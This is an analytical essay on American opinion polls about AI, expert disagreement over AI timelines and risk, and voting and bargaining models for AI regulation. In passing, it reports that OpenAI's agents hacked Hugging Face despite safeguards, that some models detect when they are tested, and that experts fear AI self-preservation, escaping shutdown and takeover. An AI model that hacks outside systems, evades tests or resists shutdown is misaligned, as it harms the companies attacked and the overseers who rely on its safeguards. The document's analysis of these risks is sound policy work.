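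AI experts are much more hopeful about AI than the public. For *How the US Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 US-based experts found through AI conferences. It found that 56 percent of the experts, but only 17 percent of the public, thought AI would have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. The experts know more about the technology, but they also chose to work on it and often profit from it. The gap nearly disappeared on regulation, where 56 percent of the experts and 58 percent of the public worried more that the government would do too little than that it would go too far. An expert can also be hopeful about AI and still fear a disaster. In the 2024 survey of AI researchers that Alexander cites, between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to extinction or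 something similarly bad.

### What "slower" and "safer" leave out

Americans choose safety over speed by large margins. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 81 percent said safety was more important than staying at the forefront of innovation, and 14 percent disagreed, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026). A year earlier, Gallup found that 80 percent would keep rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. But people can prefer safety and still oppose requiring a licence to train large models, perhaps because they think lawsuits would work better or do not trust the authority that would issue it.

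Support for a pause depends heavily on the alternatives people are offered. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause in developing advanced AI until it was proven safe. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, so many people must have supported both. In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked people to choose one of four options. Only 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until somebody could evaluate its safety, while 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Concern about AI had not fallen between the two surveys. Sanders could cite the first to support his bill, and Amodei could cite the second to support pacing.

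Mentioning the benefits of AI also changes the answers. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* cites a 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 72 percent preferred to slow AI down and 8 percent to speed it up. Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* (2024) reports a January 2024 poll in which respondents were told that faster development could make lives better and economies richer, but also that it posed safety risks. In that poll, 47 percent supported slowing down and 24 percent supported speeding up, a ratio of about two to one, compared with nine to one in the earlier poll.

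Fear of extinction varies even more. In September, 73 percent told Quinnipiac they were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". In March, only 41 percent told YouGov they were concerned that "a technology will cause the end of the human race on Earth" (YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*). Taken literally, YouGov's question is broader because it covers any technology, but it does not name AI, and "will cause the end" is a much stronger claim than "could potentially threaten". The wording may not account for the whole difference, because YouGov also uses an opt-in panel and OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face between the two surveys.

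People are also less willing to pay for AI infrastructure than to approve of it. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37 percent would support a new data centre in their area and 28 percent would oppose it. Support fell to 23 percent if the centre added $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12 percent if it added $50. None of the polls on safety included a similar drawback to slower AI, such as more expensive services or a medicine that arrives five years late. Support for a slowdown might have fallen in the same way if they had.

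People also disagree about who should oversee AI. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters wanted a careful approach to AI, but 28 percent wanted the technology industry to oversee it, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations all ranked above the companies. People may well prefer scientists to politicians when a poll includes scientists as an option. According to Quinnipiac, nearly three-quarters of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so the 28 percent who chose the industry in the Fox poll may have done so because they had a low opinion of the alternatives.

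Trust in government also depends on who is governing. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the federal government's ability to regulate AI. A Democrat might want strict licensing in principle but not want Trump's appointees to decide which companies get a licence.

### Do voters care enough?

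Politicians pay attention to salience, or how important an issue is to voters compared with others, and AI has had little of it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues. Only about 2 percent did both, while 25 percent thought extinction likely but did not prioritize AI.

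People who leave AI off their list of priorities may still care about it but feel powerless. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks, but added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Others may leave it off because no candidate offers a solution they believe in. In AP-NORC's poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23 percent preferred the Democrats and 21 percent the Republicans.

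Low salience weakens a majority's influence on politicians. Suppose 80 of every 100 voters support the licence and 20 oppose it. If one supporter in 40 would change her vote over the issue, a politician who opposes the licence loses two votes. If one opponent in four would change his, perhaps because his job depends on building data centres, a politician who supports it loses five. Opposing the licence is then safer for a politician, even before any campaign spending.

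The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often organise better than large ones. If licensing prevents accidents, every citizen benefits a little whether or not she campaigned for it, so she has little reason to campaign. A company that stands to lose billions from licensing has a strong reason to hire lobbyists. Campaign groups exist partly to overcome this problem, but they need donors.

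How much the public cares about AI can change quickly, and Jain's poll came before the hacking of Hugging Face and the public argument about pacing. By October, data centres had become prominent in major midterm races. In the Politico poll, 29 percent named higher electricity costs as their main concern, while 21 percent named job losses. This suggests that AI may first influence votes through concern about household bills, which would help opponents of data centres more than supporters of a licence.

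### Are these opinions real?

Some people will give pollsters an opinion on almost anything. In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), George Bishop and colleagues asked residents of the Cincinnati area about the Public Affairs Act, which did not exist, and about a third took a position on it. Few Americans have thought about thresholds for training AI models, so some of their answers to poll questions on the subject may reflect just as little thought.

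Eileen Yam of Pew told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that AI is not at the front of most people's minds, so Pew avoids technical terms such as "algorithmic bias" and often lets people say they are not sure. On some questions, about a fifth do. But fewer people may be undecided than before. Research!America's *As AI becomes mainstream, public opinion shifts* (2026) reports that 9 percent of people were not sure whether AI was mainly a benefit or a risk to people's lives, down from about 15 to 17 percent in earlier surveys. The share who saw it mainly as a risk rose from 33 percent in 2020 to 49 percent in 2026.

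The usual reply to the objection is that concern has been steady. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited jumped from 38 to 52 percent between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. It then stayed at about that level, at 51, 50 and 52 percent. Quinnipiac's results also barely changed between March and September 2026, despite the summer's incidents. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives went from 55 to 53 percent.

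A steady average is weaker evidence than it looks, because random answers would also produce one. But random answers would not favour concern over excitement by more than five to one, or differ consistently between the parties. Not every trend is steady, either. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI improved for two years and then cooled. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten respondents think AI does more harm than good, up from 31 percent a year earlier.

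People can also hold mixed views without being confused, for example by expecting better medicines from AI while fearing an accident. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5 percent of Americans expected AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7 percent expected valuable ones, so at least a fifth must have expected both. More people thought it would make life better for the average person (45.4 percent) than worse (34.9 percent).

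The unease therefore looks real and fairly durable, and a politician can safely assume that voters will still be worried about AI next year. Opinions on particular rules are probably much easier to change. It is harder to predict whether voters would support a licence after hearing its costs, and people sometimes change their minds when they have time to learn about an issue and discuss it.

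## How much of the disagreement is about facts?

Arguments about a licence for training large AI models often rest on three factual questions: how fast AI will improve, how likely people are to lose control of it, and whether safeguards work. If everyone knew the answers, Zuckerberg and Amodei could hardly disagree about how much harm one careless company might do. But a company due to start training next month would still dislike having to wait for a licence, and people would still differ over whether an earlier cure for cancer is worth a slightly higher risk of disaster.

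Without an oracle, researchers have tried to find out how far argument and evidence can bring people together.

### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) describes an experiment with 22 people in April and May 2023. Eleven were sceptical about the danger from AI, including nine "superforecasters", who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The other eleven were experts who were worried about it. For eight weeks, the participants read, argued online and by video, and made forecasts. In the experiment, "existential catastrophe" meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

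| Median answer | Sceptics | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before the debate | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after the debate | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI outperforms people in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

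The worried experts changed their estimates more than the sceptics did, but often for reasons other than the sceptics' arguments. Three of the six who lowered their estimates credited the attention AI risk had begun to get from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem.

The institute also asked participants to look for "cruxes", questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried expert from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

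An example from the institute shows why even a good crux does little to settle the disagreement. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1 percent might rise to 3.4 percent after alarming news. A worried expert who starts at 25 percent might fall to 6.2 percent after reassuring news on a different question. They still disagree, even though each has received news that favours the other side. This is partly because, if one foreseeable answer could settle the dispute, they would probably not be so far apart already.

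Most of the disagreement was about timing and how to reason. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried experts started from the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps but said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would shift their views. OpenAI's agents gave such a demonstration when they hacked Hugging Face, although breaking into a company's systems is easier than surviving and spreading without human help.

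Twenty-two people are too few to represent anyone else, and the worried experts came through the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. But it is normal for people to change their minds only a little in such exercises. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on scholars in various fields who had worked with their intellectual opponents. About 34 percent said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said nobody's had, and 41 percent said it was complicated.

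People who disagree about the risk may still agree about what to do. One of the sceptics thought that a 1 percent chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25 percent chance. At 0.12 percent the case for those policies is less clear, and the harm from delaying a medicine could matter more.

### How fast will AI improve?

Since the summer of 2025 the institute has surveyed AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between people, and the other half from each person's own uncertainty. So even if the experts agreed completely, they would still be quite unsure.

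The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the survey of April and May 2026, which defined AGI strictly. A commercially available system would have to beat a professional in the top tenth of their occupation at nearly all the non-physical work in every desk-based occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming this happens, the median forecast was 2050, with a one-in-four chance of 2039 or earlier.

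The panel also forecast how long a software task AI could complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR announced that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with what happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, expecting within six months what took between six and 18. The largest errors were in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a major open problem,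 such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this only a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027, although he had long considered AGI by 2030 a serious possibility.

But he and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. Someone who judges progress by the economy can therefore still think that little has changed, though a mathematician would find it hard to agree.

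New evidence changes experts' minds, though slowly. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, experts raised their forecast of AI's importance by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, where electricity scores 8. Superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89. Most of the mathematical results came after the spring survey.

### Normal technology or runaway progress?

Two well-known accounts of AI's future appeared in April 2025. One was *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but took time to spread. In their view, people and organisations have to change before AI can have its full effect, and they do so more slowly than the technology improves.

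In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) instead described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence within about a year. They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year, not their median. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls the dispute with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic". The project expects recursive self-improvement to begin within two to ten years and to make any list of things AI cannot do obsolete.

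AI progress at first ran behind the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put it at about 65 percent of the predicted pace in February and revised that to about 75 percent in July. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from these estimates that AI's contribution to research is five months ahead of the scenario. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. A company with such a system would sooner dismiss all its human researchers than keep the world's best human team and give up AI.

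METR's estimate concerns one company, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. The new forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but Anthropic has begun to delay its own work. The estimate still changed minds quickly. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months and wants a pause, though many others remain sceptical.

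Narayanan and Kapoor can point to different evidence. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check, such as mathematical proofs, and open-ended ones. When AI agents tried to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected their papers. The absence of large economic effects also fits the "normal" view. But AI is not spreading especially slowly. According to Todd, it assisted with 5.7 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, while most forecasters had expected 4 percent.

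The evidence from 2026 fits the forecasts of rapid progress better on what AI can do, and the "normal" view better on what it has done to the economy. Neither result refutes the other side. Narayanan (2026) writes in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the "normal" framework applies "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement causes a break with the past. Both accounts therefore allow several years of impressive models and an ordinary economy. Their predictions diverge once AI does most AI research, so better measurements of how much AI research AI does, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to make, could matter more than another high test score.

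The two camps already support some of the same policies. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they agree that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people want, and that AI should not control critical systems on its own. They also favour independent audits, more openness from developers, and governments that can detect a secret attempt at recursive self-improvement.

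### Could people lose control?

Forecasts about loss of control are much harder to score, because no such catastrophe has happened and one that did would leave nobody to score them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions from a 2022 contest, so their records on other questions give us little help in deciding which group to believe.

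Part of the dispute is about what sort of thing AI is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning and found two clusters of belief. Some saw AI as a controllable tool with no goals of its own, which people could turn off if it misbehaved. Others expected advanced AI to act as an agent and develop drives for self-preservation and control.

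People in the first group tended to know less about AI safety research. Forty-one percent of people less familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, thought that we could always just turn AI off, compared with 15 percent of those who knew the idea well. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research, and if so, education might reduce the disagreement.

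The evidence that sceptics of AI risk are simply unfamiliar with the arguments is modest. Familiarity with one central concept correlated at only −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which corresponds to about 5 percent of the variation in that belief. Causation may also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field randomly assigned participants one of four short readings, three warnings about technology and an ordinary news story, and the warnings had no clear effect. That counts against the idea that sceptics merely need to hear the arguments, though a few minutes of reading is a weak test. Only about one in ten of those invited responded, and very few of them were safety researchers.

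Respondents were less divided about whether to take the problem seriously. While 43 percent thought catastrophic risks were generally overstated, 77 percent thought technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have thought both.

### Would the safeguards work?

Experts agree much more about which precautions companies should take. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 specialists to rate 50 practices, and 51 replied. On average, 85 percent agreed with each practice. Ninety-eight percent supported testing models for dangerous capabilities, assessing risks before release and letting outsiders audit models.

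This shows broad support for precautions, but not that those precautions would prevent a disaster. The questions were also abstract. Someone can favour outside audits but object to a particular auditor or to letting that auditor stop a release. Schuett and colleagues chose people with a record in AGI safety and governance, and acknowledge that they were more likely to invite experts they knew. About half the respondents worked at AI companies. A sample with more open-source developers or more people who think AGI is a fantasy might have shown less support.

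Several of the least popular practices resemble the proposals that divided the industry in 2026. Avoiding sudden jumps in capability, which is close to pacing, drew the most disagreement, at 16 percent. Scrutiny by rival companies, which Musk favours, also ranked near the bottom. Registering large training runs with a government, a much weaker measure than requiring a licence, had an average rating only just above "somewhat agree".

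Companies have since adopted some of the practices. In May 2023 Schuett and colleagues found no public sign that the leading developers had a board committee on risk, a chief risk officer or an internal audit team. Anthropic and OpenAI published frameworks for managing severe risks later that year, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. OpenAI set up a board committee on safety and security in 2024, and Anthropic and OpenAI now have embedded evaluators. But OpenAI also promised a fifth of its computing power in 2023 to a new team working on how to control superintelligence, then dissolved the team the next year. Outsiders cannot easily check whether companies follow many of the other practices, such as emergency plans, because companies do not have to publish them.

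We know still less about how well the precautions work. A company can show that a safeguard blocked an attack in a test, but a more capable model may find a way around it, and some models can now detect when they are being tested. OpenAI's safeguards did not stop its agents from attacking Hugging Face.

### Are people believing what suits them?

In Field's survey, industry respondents were the most likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated. This would fit the theory that people's salaries influence their forecasts, but the survey included few industry respondents, and people may choose jobs that fit beliefs they already hold.

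Other evidence points the opposite way. Company staff in the 2023 survey supported the safety practices more strongly than academics did, although many of those staff probably worked on safety. By 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of frontier companies had signed a statement on pacing, 267 of them anonymously, according to akrolsmir's copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A slowdown could presumably reduce many signatories' pay or the value of their shares, though some may have expected it to protect their employer's lead.

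We can also infer little about whether a belief is true from a person's motive for holding it. Exciting predictions help company leaders raise money, yet Todd found that their predictions, once adjusted for a modest delay, were more accurate than most.

Financial interest cannot easily explain why the superforecasters and worried experts failed to converge in 2023, since few of the superforecasters had a stake in the industry. Group loyalty might explain it, as both sides said they would learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds. The institute thought this probably reflected trust in their peers' judgement more than a wish to fit in, but left the question open. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later reported the experiment in a journal article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

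A better test would follow the same people as their interests changed, such as before and after they joined an AI company or sold their shares in one. Rewarding accurate forecasts could also help. Forecasters in the 2022 contest still had large disagreements despite such rewards, but any reward for a forecast about 2100 would come too late to matter to them.

### What can scientific panels settle?

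Governments have set up two international bodies to give them a shared account of the evidence. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit and was first published in full in January 2025. He also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, which began work in 2026. These bodies can establish what current models do, how often incidents occur and which tests are unreliable. This is especially useful to governments that cannot test frontier models themselves.

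Panels are less helpful where there is little direct evidence. On loss of control, the 2025 safety report recorded that some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the harm would be so great. That is an honest description, but a minister deciding on the licence could use it to justify almost any choice.

Climate change shows that governments can agree on facts and still disagree about what to do. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change called human influence on warming "unequivocal", and governments approved the wording. They continued to argue about who should cut emissions and who should pay. An AI panel might report with equal confidence that a licensing requirement would reduce the risk of disaster but delay new medicines. Countries would still have to decide how much delay to accept, and those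 with frontier developers might decide differently from those without.

Experts also disagree about which institutions should decide. The Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, gathered the views of 55 AGI experts in 2023 and then asked a larger panel to rate possible rules and models of global governance. The models included a UN agency that would certify national licences, a multi-stakeholder body assisted by narrower AI systems, and placing the most powerful chips in a few computing centres under international supervision. Support was spread across several models. Many participants were futurists with an interest in global governance, and the questions were more about how to govern AGI than whether a global body should do it. A panel with more people who share Kratsios's hostility to global governance would probably have been more divided.

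## Why can more parties make agreement harder?

Even if every government and company accepted the same forecasts about AI, they might still fail to agree on a rule, and each extra party could make failure more likely. How much more likely depends on whether the new party can block a deal, change the result of a vote, or break a promise that the others are keeping. Political scientists and economists have built simple models of each case. The examples below use invented numbers unless they are attributed to a named author. They illustrate how each obstacle works and don't estimate how large it is in real talks about AI.

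### One more veto

In an invented example, a scale measures how strictly the law controls the training of large AI models, from 0 for no control to 10 for a complete ban. The current law is at 2. Any change needs every party's consent, and each party accepts only proposals closer to its ideal than 2 is. The parties join the talks one at a time.

| Party's ideal | What it accepts | What everyone so far accepts |
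|---|---|---|
| 9 | Anything above 2 | Anything above 2 |
| 6 | Between 2 and 10 | Between 2 and 10 |
| 4 | Between 2 and 6 | Between 2 and 6 |
| 3 | Between 2 and 4 | Between 2 and 4 |
| 1 | Between 0 and 2 | Nothing |

The first four parties want the law to be stricter and can agree on a small change. The fifth wants it looser and rejects every change the others would accept, so the law stays at 2.

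Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defines a veto player as a person or group that must agree before a policy can change. The proposals that can defeat the status quo form its "winset". Adding a veto player can never enlarge this set, because any proposal that five veto players all accept is also accepted by the first four.

A new veto player does not always shrink the winset, though. A party with an ideal of 5 would accept anything between 2 and 8, so it could join the first four without ruling out any law they would all accept. Twenty governments with ideals between 4 and 6 could agree on a stricter law more easily than two governments with ideals of 1 and 9. The number of parties matters less than how far apart their ideals are, and especially whether any of them prefers the present law to every likely alternative.

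Vetoes also make it hard to correct a rule later. Suppose the first four parties settle on 3.5. The party at 3 will then refuse anything stricter and the other three will refuse anything looser, so the law cannot change until a party's ideal does. This is a serious drawback when the technology may look quite different in a year.

Many veto players are groups, such as a legislature that decides by majority. Tsebelis shows that on two or more issues, a divided group can leave more room for change than a united one, because different majorities within it may accept different packages, while a united group has only one set of demands. Tsebelis later tested the theory in *Veto Players* on data from industrialised countries and on EU legislation.

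Tsebelis's model can mislead anyone who assumes that change is good or that nothing happens while the law stays the same. Tsebelis takes no side on whether change is good, since vetoes can protect civil rights as well as unjust laws. And if AI models become more capable, a law that stays at 2 permits more dangerous work each year.

### Outside options, payments and linked issues

The fifth party can refuse a deal because its outside option, what it gets without one, is the law at 2. Suppose the other four threaten to close their markets to its AI products, and it considers that as bad as a law at 4. It will now accept anything less strict than 4, so all five can agree on a value between 2 and 4. The threat works only if the fifth party believes it, and closing a market also hurts the customers there.

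A good outside option gives a party bargaining power. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, argues that self-sufficient countries such as the United States should make fewer international agreements and drive harder bargains, because most of their citizens lose little when talks fail. A small country that depends on foreign chips and models has more reason to compromise.

The four could also pay the fifth. Suppose each point between the law and a party's ideal costs that party $1 billion. Moving the law from 2 to 3 saves each of the four $1 billion and costs the fifth $1 billion. If each of the four pays the fifth $400 million, each of the five ends up $600 million better off.

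The parties that gain from an agreement have to actually compensate those that lose, not just show that they could. Kenneth Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), discusses a test proposed by some economists, under which a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do. The test can contradict itself by favouring a change from one state of the economy to another and then favouring the change back. A party with a veto also has a more practical objection, which is that compensation it never receives does not make up for its losses.

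Governments often win one another's consent by linking issues, and rarely by paying cash. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy by 1 percent of national output, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7 percent growth, and the United States promised to stop controlling domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. Each wanted something from the others that it could not get alone, and Putnam reports that they carried out nearly all of the package. Similarly, a government that cares little about testing frontier models might accept testing in return for a reliable supply of chips.

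Linking issues can also make agreement harder, because each new issue attracts the people who care most about it. When the United States prepared for talks on the law of the sea, the Defense Department cared most about sea lanes and the Interior Department about seabed mining. Putnam warns that if each group sets the national position on its own issue, other countries will almost certainly find the whole package unacceptable. A deal that combined AI testing, chips and military use could have the same problem.

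Compensating governments that object also rewards obstruction. A government that would have accepted the rule without compensation may pretend to oppose it, and the more governments are compensated, the more others will be tempted to do the same. Compensation cannot resolve every objection. Someone who believes that nobody has the right to risk human extinction will not change her mind because her country has received more chips.

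### Votes that go round in circles

Majority voting removes the fifth party's veto, but it can fail in another way. Suppose a parliament has three equal blocs and must choose among pausing the training of large models, licensing each training run, and leaving the matter to the market.

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pause | Licence | Market |
| B | Licence | Market | Pause |
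| C | Market | Pause | Licence |

Bloc C's ranking makes sense for people who fear a permanent licensing office more than a temporary pause. A and C would choose the pause over the licence, A and B would choose the licence over the market, and B and C would choose the market over the pause. Each option therefore loses to another by two to one, so whatever the parliament adopts, a majority would prefer something else.

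The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. Arrow thought Congress had produced one in the 1940s when it considered federal money for education. The options were no money, money for public schools only, and money for both public and church schools.

A cycle lets whoever sets the agenda choose the result by keeping their preferred option until last. If the parliament votes first between the pause and the licence, the pause wins and then loses to the market. If it begins with the licence and the market, the licence wins and then loses to the pause. If it begins with the market and the pause, the market wins and then loses to the licence.

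The blocs might anticipate this and vote strategically. In the first of these orders, bloc A knows that if the pause wins the first vote, it will then lose to the market, A's last choice. So A votes for the licence instead, which then beats the market. But even if all the blocs think ahead, the three possible orders still produce three different winners, so a chair who expects strategic voting can still choose the outcome by choosing the order.

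Russia had a milder form of this power at the UN in November, because it wrote the first draft of the AI resolution.

### Can a better voting system prevent this?

Arrow proved that no voting system can rule out every such problem without creating another. In the modern version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out, a method for turning individual rankings into a group ranking should meet five conditions:

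- It works whatever rankings people have.
- It always produces a consistent ranking, possibly with ties but never with a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- No one person's preferences always prevail over everybody else's.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

With three or more options, no method meets all five. According to *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026), mathematicians have recently shown that the theorem formally generalises Condorcet's cycle.

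The last condition is the least obvious, and Arrow gives an example of a voting method that violates it. Three voters rank four candidates, giving 4 points to their first choice, 3 to their second and so on. Two voters rank them x, y, z, w, and the third ranks them z, w, x, y. Candidate x wins with 10 points to z's 8. If y withdraws and the voters score the other three from 3 down to 1, x and z tie with 7 points each. So x wins only if y is a candidate, even though all three voters prefer x to y. Under such a system, someone could change the result by adding a proposal with no chance of winning.

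Arrow's proof needs only two people, so the theorem does not show that large groups are worse than small ones at reaching decisions. Groups may still sometimes rank their options consistently, because the theorem concerns what could happen when people may hold any preferences at all.

Cycles disappear if the options can be arranged on a single line, here from loosest to strictest (market, licence, pause), and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Bloc C's first choice is the market, so it must now prefer the licence to the pause. The licence then beats both alternatives by two votes to one. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with an odd number of such voters, majority voting always gives a consistent ranking, with the middle voter's favourite at the top. The voters can disagree about how strict the law should be, as long as they all judge the options by strictness.

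That condition is hard to meet in AI policy. One person may see the licence as halfway between a pause and a free market, while another thinks it favours the largest companies and would prefer either a pause or a free market. A legislator may also care about fees, exemptions for open-weight models and who appoints the regulator, and these issues do not all lie on one line.

McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proves that with several such dimensions, majority cycles generally include almost every possible policy. Someone who controls the agenda could usually lead a group through a series of majority votes to almost any result, even one that every member likes less than another available policy. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, look for limits to this power. In practice, members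 can refuse to vote on an endless series of amendments, or replace a chair who abuses the position.

### How common are cycles?

Cycles seem to be uncommon in real elections. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) found that 86 percent of the elections in a large collection had an option that beat every other one head to head. In another 8 percent, at least one option tied with some rivals but lost to none. In the remaining 6 percent or so, every option lost to another, so there must have been a cycle. The collection included sports results and rankings of cities as well as votes, so it is weak evidence of how often a legislature would have a cycle over AI.

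Theoretical estimates of how often cycles occur depend on assumptions about what people want. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) puts the chance of a cycle at one in 16 for a large electorate with three options, if every way of dividing the voters among the possible rankings is equally likely. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that with random preferences, a cycle somewhere among the options becomes almost certain as the number of options grows. But a cycle among unpopular options may do no harm if another option beats them all.

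*The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) finds that voting cycles become much more likely when every head-to-head vote is nearly tied. A parliament evenly split between a pause, a licence and the market should therefore worry more about the order of its votes than one in which most members already favour the licence.

### Racing against seven rivals

Parties that want the same outcome can still fail to reach it if they do not trust one another. Suppose several AI companies each decide whether to slow down, without knowing what the others will do. The payoffs below are invented.

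| A company's choice | If all the others slow down | If at least one other races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

Every company would prefer that they all slow down, which is worth 3 to each, but a company that slows down while a rival races gets nothing. Racing is worth 2 if all the others slow down and 1 otherwise. If *p* is the chance that all the others slow down, then slowing down is worth 3*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Slowing down is better only if *p* is more than one half.

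Now suppose a company thinks each rival is 90 percent likely to slow down, and that the rivals decide independently. With six rivals, the chance that all of them slow down is 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 0.53, so the company slows down too. Adding a seventh, equally trustworthy rival lowers the chance to about 0.48, so the company races. If all eight companies reason this way, they all race and get 1 each when they could have had 3. With 20 rivals, a company would have to be almost 97 percent sure of each one to slow down.

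Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag if they all cooperate but are tempted to leave and chase a hare. The remedy is to let the companies see one another slowing down, because then none would have a reason to race.

The prisoner's dilemma is harder to solve. Suppose a company that races while all the others slow down gets 4 points instead of 2, perhaps because it takes over the market. Racing then earns a company one point more than slowing down, whatever the others do, so even perfect trust would not help. The companies would need a penalty for racing, such as a fine equivalent to 1.5 points, so that slowing down always gives the better result.

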